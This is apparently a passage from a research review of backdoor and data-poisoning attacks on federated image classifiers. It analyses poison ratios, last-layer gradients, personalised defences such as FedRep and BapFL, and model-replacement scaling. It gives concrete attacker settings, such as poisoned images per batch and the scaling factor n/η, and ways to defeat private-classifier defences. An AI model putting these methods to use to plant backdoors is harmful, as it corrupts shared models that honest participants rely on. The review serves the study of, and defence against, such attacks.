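Averaged over many batches, the gradient for the target class's bias is −r(1 − q), where r is the poison ratio and q is the target class's share of the client's own data. Its magnitude is therefore four times as large for a count of 20 as for a count of 5; the discussion of poison ratios explains where these counts come from.

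When the rule relabels only one source class, a balanced batch contains only about six images of that class. If the client triggers and relabels all of them, the gradients are about −0.10 for the target class and +0.10 for the source class, while the other eight are close to zero. Under the all-to-all rule, each class loses as many labels as it gains, so the label shares do not change and the gradients cancel.

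At the learning rate of 0.1 that Ye and colleagues use, the first step with 20 poisoned images raises the target's bias by 0.028. This increases the odds of the target label by about 3% for every image, triggered or not, so the bias alone does not create a backdoor. The weights connect the trigger to the target label. Their gradient uses the same differences, each multiplied by the image's features, which moves the target's weights towards the average features of the relabelled images. Since these images come from nine different classes, their average contains little that is specific to any one digit but all of what the trigger adds.

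This push is also temporary. As the model learns to give triggered images the target label, mean(p_k) rises from 10% towards 38%, and the gradient shrinks to zero. The push returns in later rounds if averaging has weakened the backdoor.

An honest client with unusual data can produce a similar gradient. Suppose 38% of a client's images are dogs, and the model gives "dog" an average probability of 0.80 on those images and 0.02 on the others. Then mean(p_k) is about 0.32 and the gradient for "dog" is about −0.06, nearly the same as with 5 poisoned images. With a perfect model the gradient would be zero, because mean(p_k) would also be 38%, but no CIFAR-10 model is perfect. Several defences check the last layer for signs of poisoning, and the similarity between honest and poisoned gradients is one of their difficulties.

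### What the last layer can learn alone

Perifanis and Pavlidis first trained a MobileNetV4 network centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch, such as circles, doughnuts and T-shirts. They then froze every layer except the last, which ten clients with non-IID data trained together for 50 rounds. Malicious clients stamped a 32-pixel white pattern in the bottom right corner of 20% of their images, all from classes other than doughnuts, and relabelled those images as doughnuts.

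The ASR was 0.4% without any attack, and it reached 21.9% with three malicious clients, 31.3% with five, and 54.7% with all ten. It was still rising when the experiment ended. Each figure comes from a single run. The last layer can therefore learn part of an all-to-one backdoor by itself, but slowly, because it can use only features that the frozen layers already compute.

The same study provides a rare comparison of relabelling with and without a trigger. In a separate attack, the same three malicious clients relabelled all 888 of their circles as doughnuts and left the images unaltered. They relabelled a similar number of images, 843 mixed ones, in the attack with the trigger. The ASR was 12.6% for the circles and 21.9% for the triggered images, and clean accuracy fell further in the attack on circles.

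The difference is clearer with five malicious clients, who happened to hold only 21% of the circles. Relabelling those circles had no measurable effect, because the honest clients trained on the other 79% with correct labels and outweighed the attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the success of plain relabelling depends on the share of the source class that the attackers control. Attackers who use a trigger avoid this obstacle, because honest clients have no triggered images to label correctly.

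To test the role of the last layers, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FL-PLAS*, trained one clean and one backdoored network on MNIST, split each into a feature extractor and a classifier (the last layers), and assembled all four combinations. The two networks with the backdoored classifier gave the target label to 100% of triggered images, even though one had a clean feature extractor. The two with the clean classifier gave it to 10%, which is the floor when images already in the target class count as successes, so the backdoor was in effect gone.

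By this test, the backdoor is in the classifier. But Zhang and colleagues used LeNet, a small network they describe as having four layers, two of them in the classifier. A two-layer classifier can do more with ordinary features than the single layer in the sketch experiment, which may explain why their classifier reached 100% and the sketch model did not.

### When clients keep the classifier private

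If the backdoor depends on the classifier, clients could protect themselves by not sharing their classifier layers, so that a malicious client's changes to those layers never reach anyone else. Some forms of personalised federated learning already work this way, because clients with different data often do better with slightly different models.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, were the first to test whether personalised federated learning stops backdoors. They tried four kinds of trigger against six personalised methods, in 600 experiments on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. CIFAR-10 was divided among 100 clients with α = 0.5. Training ran for 1,000 rounds, and one malicious client took part in every tenth round. It followed the normal training procedure but had poisoned half its images. One of the triggers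 was a 3×3 grid pattern in the bottom right corner, and its target class on CIFAR-10 was class 9, "truck".

This attack is weak by the standards of the field. On CIFAR-10, only 275 of 50,000 training images (0.55%) had a trigger. Under FedAvg, the grid pattern still reached an attack success rate of 89.2% with ResNet-18, a fairly large network, and 76.5% with a small convolutional network.

The personalised methods split into two groups. Four of them share the whole model and let each client adapt it, for example by further training on its own images. These did not help, although one, pFedMe, looked more resistant until the researchers doubled the amount of local training. The other two methods share only part of the model, and both resisted:

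- In FedRep, each client keeps the last layer private. The ASR stayed below 20% for a trigger that blends a cartoon picture into the whole image, and below 10% for the other three.
- In FedBN, each client keeps the batch normalisation layers private. These layers rescale the outputs of other layers to suit the client's data. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ASR of all four triggers stayed below 20%.

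To find the reason in FedRep, Qin and colleagues plotted the features that the shared layers computed for images from the malicious client and four honest clients. Most triggered images formed a single cluster, so the shared layers had learned to recognise the trigger. But the honest clients' last layers had never learned to connect that cluster with the target label.

Their follow-up experiment supports the same point. They took models backdoored during ordinary federated training, reset the last layer to random values and trained only that layer on each client's clean images. With the small network, the ASR of the grid pattern fell from 76.5% to 6.4%. Training the last layer further without resetting it left the ASR at 71.0%.

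In ResNet-18, however, replacing the last layer only reduced the ASR from 89.2% to 39.3%. The new layer had not been trained on any triggered images with false labels, yet it still assigned more than a third of triggered images to the target class. The shared layers must therefore have given many triggered images features that resemble those of real trucks. A backdoor can thus consist of both features that respond to the trigger and a last layer that converts those features into a label. The shared layers contained more of the backdoor in ResNet-18 than in the smaller network.

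### How far the protection extends

Later work has not confirmed the result for FedBN. Ye and colleagues found that FedBN gave negligible protection. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) proposed a trigger that alters an image's frequency content and compared it with a plain BadNets patch under FedBN. The plain patch had an ASR of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and between 92% and 98% on three other datasets.

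The amount of poisoning probably explains most of the disagreement. Birhan and colleagues made 10 of 100 clients malicious and sampled ten clients per round, so each round had one malicious client on average. Qin and colleagues included one only every tenth round. Their results also suggest that FedBN is fragile. When every client had the same mix of classes, the private layers became more alike, and FedBN no longer protected ResNet-18 from the blended trigger.

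Private classifiers have held up better against plain poisoning. Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a defence and tested it with up to 90% of clients malicious, each poisoning 30% of its data with an all-to-one trigger. On MNIST with 90% of clients malicious, FedAvg gave the target label to every triggered image, while models with private classifiers gave it to 10%, the floor for this measure. Their clean accuracy was 94%, compared with 97% under FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 35% of triggered images under FedAvg and 5% with private classifiers. That difference is less impressive because the attack worked poorly even without a defence.

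Protection also depends on how much of the network stays private. In a CIFAR-10 test with 90% malicious clients, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10.9% when clients shared 11 layers of a MobileNet network and 36.9% when they shared 12. The higher rate was about the same as with plain averaging, and sharing the extra layer raised clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Ye and colleagues saw a similar jump with VGG11, an 11-layer network. When clients shared six layers instead of seven, the ASR of ordinary attacks fell by more than 40 percentage points, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. "Keeping the classifier private" may therefore mean withholding one layer or nearly half of the network.

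### Mismatched classifiers and BapFL

The description of the standard recipe comes from Ye and colleagues, who designed their experiments to break this protection. They used FedPer, in which clients train all layers together but keep the classifier private. On MNIST, the 50 clients, two of them malicious, shared the first three of the model's four layers.

Plain poisoning with the grid trigger had an ASR of 14.36% on MNIST. Scaling the malicious updates by a factor of five raised it to 37.15%. BapFL, the attack Ye and colleagues propose, reached 94.21%, with clean accuracy at 98.6%. Its ASR was 80.93% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.89% on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over the last 50 rounds of five runs.

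Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of plain poisoning to differences between clients' classifiers. Each classifier divides the space of image features into regions, one for each digit. The malicious client trains its shared layers to place triggered images in the region that its own classifier labels "2". Another client's classifier has different boundaries, so it may still label the same features "7".

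They attribute the differences between the borders to the clients' different data and to the poisoning itself. When 38% of the labels in a batch are "2", the malicious client's classifier shifts to fit them, as the bias calculation shows. The region it classifies as "2" grows, so the shared layers need to move triggered images only a short distance to reach it, but no other client's classifier then labels those images "2".

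BapFL removes both mismatches during the malicious client's training. The poisoned images no longer change the classifier, and the shared layers learn to place triggered images where many slightly different classifiers would classify them as "2". Addressing only the mismatch that poisoning causes gave 78.46% on MNIST, and addressing both gave 94.21%. Most of the improvement over plain poisoning came from keeping the poisoned images from changing the malicious client's own classifier. The attack requires control of local training as well as altered images.

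Two further results fit the explanation. BapFL's ASR on MNIST fell from 99.96% at α = 3, where the clients' data were more alike, to 46.82% at α = 0.1, where their classifiers differ most. The scaling attack improved from 37% to 57% when the number of malicious clients rose from two to five, although only two took part in any one round. Five clients have five different classifiers, so the shared layers had to work with a wider range of decision boundaries. The additional poisoned images may also have contributed.

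Ye and colleagues also tested six defences against BapFL on MNIST. Only one brought its ASR below 10%, and a modified attack largely overcame that defence. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Lurking in the shadows* that a trigger optimised together with the model succeeds against ten personalised methods, including FedRep and FedBN.

These experiments show that the backdoor can be in the shared layers as well as the classifier. Plain all-to-one poisoning puts much of it in the classifier, because changing the classifier is the easiest way to fit the false labels. When changes to the classifier do not reach other clients, the shared layers can produce nearly all of the backdoor's effect by making a triggered image look like the target class to any reasonable classifier.

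### Several targets at once

An all-to-one backdoor lets the attacker make the model predict only one target class. Attackers who want to choose between several target classes need a separate trigger for each. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* lists the limit of one backdoor per model as a weakness of earlier federated attacks.

Its own method creates triggers for all target classes at once. Each trigger covers the whole image but changes each pixel only slightly. The malicious clients develop each class's trigger on images that really belong to that class, so the trigger takes on the class's characteristics. They then merge their versions into one. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to an image from another class, and if the attack works, the model assigns the image the trigger's class.

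The method changes no labels. In the bias calculation, a malicious client's label shares therefore stay the same, and relabelling does not push the last layer. The paper also argues that correct labels do less damage to accuracy on the target class.

It is less clear how far the result is a backdoor in the usual sense, because a trigger that carries the features of a class might fool a clean model, as IBA's did. The paper reports an ASR of 77.39% for a "zero-shot" attack, which transfers finished triggers. This suggests that the triggers work largely without a backdoor in the model.

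With fixed triggers and false labels, adding targets makes the attack harder to train. A client that poisons 20 images per batch and divides them among ten targets has only two for each, and the network has to tell the triggers apart as well as detect them. Triggers can also interfere with one another. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) examines a setting in which the participants hold different features of the same records, such as a bank and a shop with data on the same customers. In that setting, some combinations of triggers weakened the attack slightly and others drastically. The study also found that existing methods cannot balance the strength of the attack across target classes. Vertical systems divide the model as well as the data, so these results may not apply to clients who each train a complete image classifier.

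## How many poisoned images per batch are enough

Whether two triggered images per target could be enough depends on how many a single-target backdoor needs. Most studies do not measure this and use either 5 or 20 images in a batch of 64, both numbers taken from the same paper.

### Where 5 and 20 come from

On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues poisoned 5 images in each batch for the pixel pattern and 20 for semantic backdoors, which respond to natural features of cars. The attacker had only 27 training images of green cars, 18 of cars with racing stripes and 9 of cars in front of a striped wall. The last two sets contained fewer than 20 images, so some images must have appeared more than once in the same batch. They added random noise to the images to help the model generalise. Like Gu and colleagues, they filled the rest of each batch with correctly labelled images so that the network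 could learn the difference between clean and poisoned ones.

The count of 20 therefore began with a few repeated photographs. Xie and colleagues then used it for the bar pattern on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. Ye and colleagues and Lian and colleagues later extended it to Fashion-MNIST. Dao and colleagues poison 20 images per batch on every dataset, including CIFAR-10, four times the usual number for that dataset.

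The number of poisoned images per batch varies even within one paper. Xie and colleagues poisoned 20 images per batch on Tiny ImageNet in their main experiments, 5 when they tested the Multi-Krum defence, and 4 in another appendix test. Lian and colleagues noticed that the two public versions of the paper list different poison ratios in the table of settings.

Outside this line of work, the ratios vary much more. Lian and colleagues tabulated the settings of nineteen studies of attacks by several clients. FCBA, a 2024 attack in which 14 clients hold different combinations of trigger parts, poisons 2 to 4 of every 64 images, depending on the dataset. A 2024 attack on Internet-of-Things systems poisons half of every batch, and a 2025 attack with fractal triggers poisons 30%. One 2026 attack uses 10% by default and 5% in a follow-up test, and another varies the ratio from 1% to 10%. A 2025 paper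 gives its ratio as 50% in a table and 10% in the text, and several papers give no figure.

### The first pixel-pattern experiment

In the paper that introduced the count of 5 poisoned images per batch, poisoned data alone left the backdoor accuracy at the 10% floor. The backdoor worked only when Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model replacement, which scales up the malicious update so that the attacker's model replaces the shared one.

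To succeed, the pixel-pattern attacker also needed 20,000 clean images, or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With fewer, the local model overfitted and labelled most inputs as birds. In the semantic experiments, each malicious client trained on 640 clean images, the same number as the other clients. At 5 poisoned images per batch, an attacker with 20,000 clean images trains on more than 1,500 triggered images per pass over the data, compared with about 50 for an attacker with 640.

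Even at the higher count of 20 poisoned images per batch of 64, an attacker who planted semantic backdoors through data poisoning alone had to control 20% of the participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%.

### How the batch gradient combines clean and poisoned images

If b of the B images in a batch are poisoned, the gradient for the batch is

g = (1 − r) g_clean + r g_poison, where r = b/B

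Here g_clean is the average gradient of the correctly labelled images, g_poison is the average gradient of the poisoned ones, and r is the poison ratio. The weights on g_clean and g_poison are 0.92 and 0.08 with 5 poisoned images in 64, and 0.69 and 0.31 with 20.

Poisoned images have more influence at the start of an attack than these weights suggest. In the calculation for the last layer's bias, each image pushes up the score of its label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. Suppose an accurate model gives a probability of 0.95 to the correct label of each clean image and 0.01 to the target label of each triggered one. The 59 clean images then push with a total strength of 59 × 0.05 = 2.95, and the 5 triggered images with 5 × 0.99 = 4.95.

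The poisoned images push the local model less as training goes on. Once the model gives triggered images the target label with a probability of 0.9, five poisoned images push with a total strength of only 0.5, or 0.1 each. A small number can therefore be effective, and adding more helps little once the local model has learned the backdoor.

A batch can still contain too few poisoned images for the training time available. A single triggered image starts with a strength of 0.99, compared with 3.15 for the 63 clean images, so the model needs more steps to learn the trigger. If a client stops training before its local model has reliably learned the trigger, it sends back a weak backdoor, which averaging weakens further.

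Poisoning too many images causes a different problem. The table compares a perfect classifier that has no backdoor with a model that labels every image "2". It shows what share of a malicious client's batch each would label as the attacker wants, if all ten digits are equally common.

| Poisoned images in 64 | Perfect classifier, no backdoor | Always answers "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 11.4% |
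| 5 | 93.0% | 17.0% |
| 20 | 71.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 | 43.8% | 66.3% |
| 64 | 10.0% | 100% |

A model with a working backdoor would score 100% in every row. With one poisoned image per batch, a classifier without a backdoor scores almost as well, so there is little to gain from learning the trigger. With 64, a model that ignores the image and always predicts the target label also scores 100%, and this is much easier to learn than the trigger. Including clean images in the batch lowers that model's score.

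### The sweep from 1 to 64

Xie and colleagues saw both problems when they varied the number of poisoned images per batch from 1 to 64. They used the same setup as in their tests of trigger size and position, with four attackers and scaled updates. The ASR rose with the number of poisoned images and then fell. They attribute the fall to scaling up a local model that performs poorly on the main task. The scaling factor of 100 exactly offsets the averaging, since 100 × 0.1/10 = 1, so the shared model takes on the attacker's whole change, including the damage to the main task.

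When the attackers poisoned the full batch, the shared model had to relearn the main task on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy returned to normal after 90 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Tiny ImageNet. The MNIST model did not recover and kept classifying every input as "2", with a clean accuracy of about 10%. Xie and colleagues call that model overfitted but do not explain why this happened only on MNIST.

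Scaling probably causes much of the fall at high counts. Without it, a ruined local model would have a weight of one hundredth in the shared model, and the honest clients could repair most of the damage. The sweep therefore does not set an upper limit on poisoned images per batch for unscaled attacks. It may also understate the effect of a few poisoned images, because each one contained only a quarter of the pattern.

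Another of their tests suggests that very few poisoned images can be enough when the updates are scaled. A single attacker with the complete pattern sent four scaled updates, each with about a quarter as many poisoned images per batch as the four attackers used. The single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with 1 poisoned image in 64 against the four attackers' 4, but worse on MNIST, with 5 against 20.

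Xie and colleagues then kept the poison ratio unchanged but let the single attacker use only a quarter of its data for each update. This time its backdoor faded faster than the four attackers' backdoor on all three image datasets. Both methods cut the poisoned images to about a quarter, but the second also removed three quarters of the clean ones. That may be why the results for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet reversed, and it would fit the earlier finding that a pixel pattern needs plenty of clean data. The evidence is indirect because the tests compared the single attacker with the four attackers and did not compare the two methods directly.

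### Batch, client, round and federation

A poison ratio of 31% means that 31% of the images in one batch on one malicious client are poisoned. The share is much smaller when the honest clients' images are included.

In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, each selected client trains for 20 steps per round on batches of 64 images, so five clients process 6,400 images in total. On MNIST, the two malicious clients poison 20 images in each of their 40 combined batches. That is 800 images, or 12.5% of the round's total. On CIFAR-10, they poison 200 images, or 3.1%. Only 2 of the 50 clients (4%) are malicious, and on MNIST they poison 31.25% of each batch. If all clients hold the same number of images, the poisoned share of the whole federation's data is therefore 1.25% for MNIST and 0.31% for CIFAR-10.

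Lian and colleagues also make 4% of the clients malicious, so the shares for the whole federation are the same. The shares per round are much lower, because a round has 0.4 malicious clients on average and about 65% of rounds have none.

| Share of images that are poisoned | 20 of 64 (MNIST) | 5 of 64 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of a malicious client | 31.3% | 7.8% |
| Malicious client, one pass over its data | 31.3% | 7.8% |
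| Round in Ye and colleagues | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Average round in Lian and colleagues | 1.25% | 0.31% |
| All clients, in both studies | 1.25% | 0.31% |

Two attacks can therefore have the same poisoning ratio per batch and the same share of poisoned data in the federation, yet differ tenfold in what reaches the server each round.

The ratio of poisoned images in a batch gives their weight only if the client combines all its images in one gradient. BapFL takes separate steps on the clean and the poisoned images. If each step averages over its own images, as Ye and colleagues' definition of the loss implies, the poisoned images as a group weigh as much as the clean ones, whether there are 5 or 20 of them.

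In one pass over a client's data, the share of its images that carry the trigger equals the per-batch ratio. If the client makes a fresh selection of images to poison in each pass, the share that has carried the trigger at least once grows. It reaches about 39% after six passes with 5 poisoned images per batch of 64, and about 98% after ten passes with 20 per batch.

Extra passes by malicious clients also raise the share of poisoned images per round. In the repeated attack of Xie and colleagues, four of the ten clients in every round are malicious, and they make ten passes over their data while the honest clients make one. If all clients hold equally many images, about 27% of the MNIST images processed in a round are poisoned, whereas one pass per client would again give 12.5%.

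Dao and colleagues point out that the overall proportion of poisoned samples in the federation depends on whether the malicious clients share a dataset, and that studies differ on this, usually without comment. They give each malicious client its own data.

### Cutting the count to a half and a quarter

Lian and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the number of poisoned images needed, from experiments that vary little else. In arm B, four malicious clients use the complete trigger and poison the usual number of images. In arms B-q2 and B-q4, the same clients send the same number of updates but poison half and a quarter as many images, an average of 2.5 and 1.25 per batch on CIFAR-10. Arm A has one malicious client poisoning the usual number, so its expected total of poisoned images is the same as in B-q4.

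The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds in which only honest clients trained. The table gives averages over five runs, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. The paper reports the ASR for arms A and B. The values for B-q2 and B-q4 follow from the differences between arms listed in its appendix.

| Arm | Malicious clients | Poisoned per batch | ASR at end of attack | ASR 100 rounds later |
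|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, B | 4 | 5 | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, B-q2 | 4 | 2.5 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, B-q4 | 4 | 1.25 | 80.6% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10, A | 1 | 5 | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, B | 4 | 20 | 94.4% | 79.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, B-q2 | 4 | 10 | 87.3% | 66.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, B-q4 | 4 | 5 | 70.8% | 47.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, A | 1 | 20 | 29.9% | 19.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the number of poisoned images per batch made surprisingly little difference. Poisoning a quarter as many images lowered the ASR at the end of the attack by an average of 6.4 percentage points (range 5.4 to 7.6 across runs). About one triggered image per batch, or 0.08% of the federation's images, was enough for an ASR above 80%. After 100 honest rounds the average gap was 8.2 points, but in at least one run the smaller number of poisoned images gave the higher ASR.

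On Fashion-MNIST, the same cut lowered ASR in all five runs, by an average of 23.6 points at the end of the attack and 32.0 points 100 rounds later. A backdoor can thus have a high ASR during the attack but persist less well afterward. B-q2 was only 7 points below B when the attack stopped, but more than 12 points below it after 100 rounds.

The number of triggered images does not explain the difference between the datasets. In B-q4, a malicious client of average size used about 59 triggered images per update on CIFAR-10 and about 94 on Fashion-MNIST. Malicious clients made six passes over their data on CIFAR-10 (about 47 training steps) and two on Fashion-MNIST (about 19). The extra steps may explain the difference, but the networks also differ, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

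A single preliminary run, which Lian and colleagues used to choose their settings, suggests that the extra passes matter. With 5 poisoned images per batch on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 72.7% when malicious clients made two passes, 81.5% with four and 83.8% with six. Going from two passes to six added 11 points, more than the attackers lost by poisoning a quarter as many images.

Arms A and B-q4 show most clearly that the total number of poisoned images does not decide the outcome. Both arms have the same expected total, but the ASR at the end of the attack was 29 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 41 points higher on Fashion-MNIST when four clients supplied the images instead of one. One reason is that the server weights every update equally, however many poisoned images are behind it. A client that has already learned the trigger gains little from more examples, while another malicious client adds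 a whole new update. Four clients also take part more often, so honest training has less time to erase the backdoor between malicious updates.

With 14 malicious clients, halving the number of poisoned images per batch changed the average ASR by no more than 1.5 points on either dataset, both at the end of the attack and 100 rounds later.

Lian and colleagues added the reduced counts after seeing their main results, and chose the two combinations of dataset and network with those results in mind. The size of the effect may well differ for other combinations. The large gap between one and four malicious clients is better supported, because it has the same direction in every run of their main experiments.

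### One count, many results

No number of poisoned images per batch is enough by itself. Attacks with the two customary counts have had almost every possible result.

| Study | Dataset | Poisoned in 64 | Conditions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5 | Data poisoning only | 10%, the floor |
| Lian and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 4 malicious clients of 100 | 87.0% |
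| Dao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10 malicious clients of 100 | 58.2% |
| Dao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 | Scaled updates in a single round | 99.4% |
| Lian and colleagues | MNIST | 20 | 1 malicious client, convolutional network | 41.5% |
| Lian and colleagues | MNIST | 20 | 1 malicious client, fully connected network | 86.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | MNIST | 20 | 2 of 5 clients in every round, private classifiers | 14.4% |

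Network type alone made a 45-point difference on MNIST. Ye and colleagues used the highest share of poisoned images per round in the table, but plain poisoning largely failed because clients did not share their classifiers.

The most instructive comparison is between the two CIFAR-10 attacks that used several malicious clients without scaling their updates. Dao et al. and Lian et al. both divided the data among 100 clients with α = 0.5, selected ten at random each round, and trained a ResNet-18. Their triggers are about the same size, a 5×5 pattern and four bars totaling 24 pixels. Dao et al. poisoned 3.1% of the federation's images, ten times as many as Lian et al., but their ASR was 29 points lower.

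The most likely cause is the server's learning rate, which is effectively 1 in Lian and colleagues' experiments and appears to be 0.1 in Dao and colleagues'. In a separate test, Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate makes the fixed-pattern backdoor effective sooner and raises its ASR during the attack, but also makes it fade faster once the attack stops.

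## How local poisoning survives averaging

The server's learning rate, η, matters so much because each update enters the shared model with weight η/n, where n is the number of clients per round. With ten clients per round, that weight is 1/10 in Lian and colleagues' experiments and 1/100 in Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

### How averaging dilutes one update

Suppose a malicious client trains its copy of the shared model G into X, a model with a working backdoor. Its update is X − G. If the honest updates add up to roughly zero, the next shared model is

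G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n)(X − G(t))

If X has a weight of 1/100 in the average, every parameter moves 1% of the way from G to X. The attack success rate (ASR) may not change at all, because a 7 with the trigger counts as a success only when the model's score for "2" exceeds its score for "7".

A client that takes part repeatedly can close the gap in small steps. If it aims for the same X each time, the distance left after k of its updates is (1 − η/n)^k of the original distance. Getting halfway takes 7 updates when the weight η/n is a tenth, and 69 when it is a hundredth. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, each client takes part in one round in ten on average, so 69 updates take about 690 rounds. The attacker would need even longer in practice, because honest clients pull the parameters back in the meantime. The unscaled pixel-pattern attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which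 never rose above the 10% floor, had a weight of a hundredth, and their experiments ran for only 100 rounds.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues solved the averaging rule for the model that an attacker would have to send. For X to become the next shared model, the malicious client's model L_m must satisfy

X = G + (η/n) [ (L_m − G) + Σ (L_i − G) ]

where the sum now runs over the honest clients only. Rearranging gives

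L_m − G = (n/η)(X − G) − Σ (L_i − G)

The attacker does not know the honest updates, but they mostly cancel once training has nearly converged, so the attacker can ignore the last term. This leaves the attacker's ordinary update multiplied by a scaling factor γ = n/η.

The settings Xie and colleagues used for scaled attacks fit this formula. With n = 10 and η = 0.1, n/η is 100, which is the scaling factor γ they used, so γη/n = 1. If a parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants 0.90, the attacker scales the difference of 0.40 up to an update of 40, which averaging reduces back to 0.40.

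Their paper prints the ratio inverted, as γ = η/N, and attributes it to Bagdasaryan and colleagues. In their notation, N is the number of all clients, which is 100 in the image experiments, so the printed formula gives 0.001 and would shrink the update a thousandfold. Correcting the inversion gives N/η = 1,000, which is still not the factor of 100 that they used. To get 100, N must be the number of selected clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count all clients in their version of the rule, but with η = 1, which also gives 100. The error does not affect the experiments, but an attack implemented from the printed formula will fail.

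The attack works even if the honest updates do not cancel perfectly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that these updates are almost at right angles to one another. Nine of them, each of length s, add up to a length of about 3s, while a malicious update that starts at length s has length 100s after scaling. The new shared model is therefore X plus a small disturbance.

The attacker also does not need the full factor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, backdoor accuracy was already high with factors below 100. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues measured an ASR above 90% for any factor over 40, although four attackers each sent an update in that test. Larger factors hardly changed the ASR immediately after the attack, but they raised the ASR measured 90 rounds later.

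### What scaling costs the attacker

Scaling also carries damage to the main task into the shared model, as the tests with fully poisoned batches showed. With γ = 110 on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 classes. Xie and colleagues found that more complex networks lost more accuracy, while their small model for loan records lost none.

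Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, report that a single scaled update left clean accuracy unaffected on CIFAR-10, and that scaling factors well above 100 did not break their word-prediction model. Whether scaling lowers clean accuracy therefore depends on how good the attacker's model X is and how far the attacker's training has moved it from the global model G.

Attackers can also overshoot if several of them send fully scaled updates in the same round. When four attackers did this in experiments by Xie and colleagues, the shared model moved about four times as far as intended, and the attack performed poorly on every dataset. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoid this by having attackers in the same round divide one scaled update among themselves.

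An update scaled to 100 times its natural size is also easy to notice if the server can see individual updates, and a cap on update size removes most of its effect. Xie and colleagues tested their attack against two robust aggregation rules only in its unscaled form, because the scaled form is easier to detect.

### One injection or many

A single-shot attack relies on one scaled update from a malicious client, while a multi-shot attack builds up the backdoor over many rounds, usually without scaling. Xie and colleagues use the multi-shot attack to test how easily a backdoor gets into the shared model, and the single-shot attack to test how quickly it fades.

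The term "single-shot" can be misleading, because each attacker injects only once but the whole attack can include several injections. In Xie and colleagues' MNIST experiment, four attackers sent their scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. The number of injections matters. When Lian and colleagues reran this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, one attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers who injected once each.

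An unscaled attack can gain weight in the average only by using more malicious clients. The four malicious clients in each round of Xie and colleagues' multi-shot attack have a combined weight of 0.4 on MNIST, where η is 1, and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. If all four submitted the same model X and honest clients' updates did not pull the shared model back, it would cover 92% of the distance to X in five rounds on MNIST, but 87% in 50 rounds on CIFAR-10.

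More frequent attacks usually give a higher ASR while they last. *STAIN-FL* (2026) uses triggers that fit the image's context instead of a grid. Under FedAvg, its continuous attacks reached an average peak ASR of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for sparse attacks. However, peak ASR was a poor predictor of how much of the backdoor remained later.

### Forced and random participation

Xie and colleagues put all four malicious clients in every round, leaving six places for random selection. If the server had drawn all ten participants at random from the 100 clients, the four would have been selected together in about one of every 18,700 rounds.

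They did this to see the difference between two kinds of trigger quickly, without the noise of random selection. That is a sensible way to compare triggers, but it gives little idea of how dangerous four malicious clients would be in a real system.

Random selection spreads the same updates over a longer time, and honest training in the rounds between can undo them. Lian and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Their four attackers are either selected at random over 200 rounds or join every round for 20 rounds, so the expected number of malicious updates is 80 in both cases (0.4 × 200 and 4 × 20).

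A milder way to force participation is to include one malicious client at fixed intervals. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compared this with random sampling for the same share of malicious clients and found that the two behaved similarly, with the fixed schedule slightly more effective. The problem with Xie and colleagues' experiments is therefore more the number of attackers in each round than the regular schedule.

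Many papers do not give enough detail for readers to judge how the poisoning survived averaging. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers that use Xie and colleagues' attack as a baseline. Eight do not state whether the malicious clients were forced into training rounds or selected by sampling, and only one states whether those clients scaled their updates.

### Why attacks start near convergence

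In almost every experiment in this literature, the shared model learns its main task before the attack begins. Xie and colleagues wait until round 10 on MNIST, 20 on Tiny ImageNet and 200 on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 clean rounds, to 74% accuracy.

Poisoning can survive averaging partly because honest updates largely cancel near convergence, as the derivation of model replacement shows. An honest update has a part that most clients share and a part that reflects the client's own images. Averaging preserves the shared part, while the individual parts largely cancel. Early in training, all clients are still learning the same basic shapes, so the shared part is large and overwrites whatever an attacker has put in those parameters. Near convergence, the updates consist mostly of individual differences.

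Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors from the first rounds soon faded, but those injected after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. When Xie and colleagues used unscaled attacks from the first round, clean accuracy stayed low and the model had trouble converging.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues defend the late start as realistic because a deployed federated model keeps learning from its users, and an attacker may get a chance at any time. This is fair for a model already in service, but starting late also favours the attacker most. The published ASRs are therefore likely to be too high for an attack on a model that has not yet converged.

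### Longer local training

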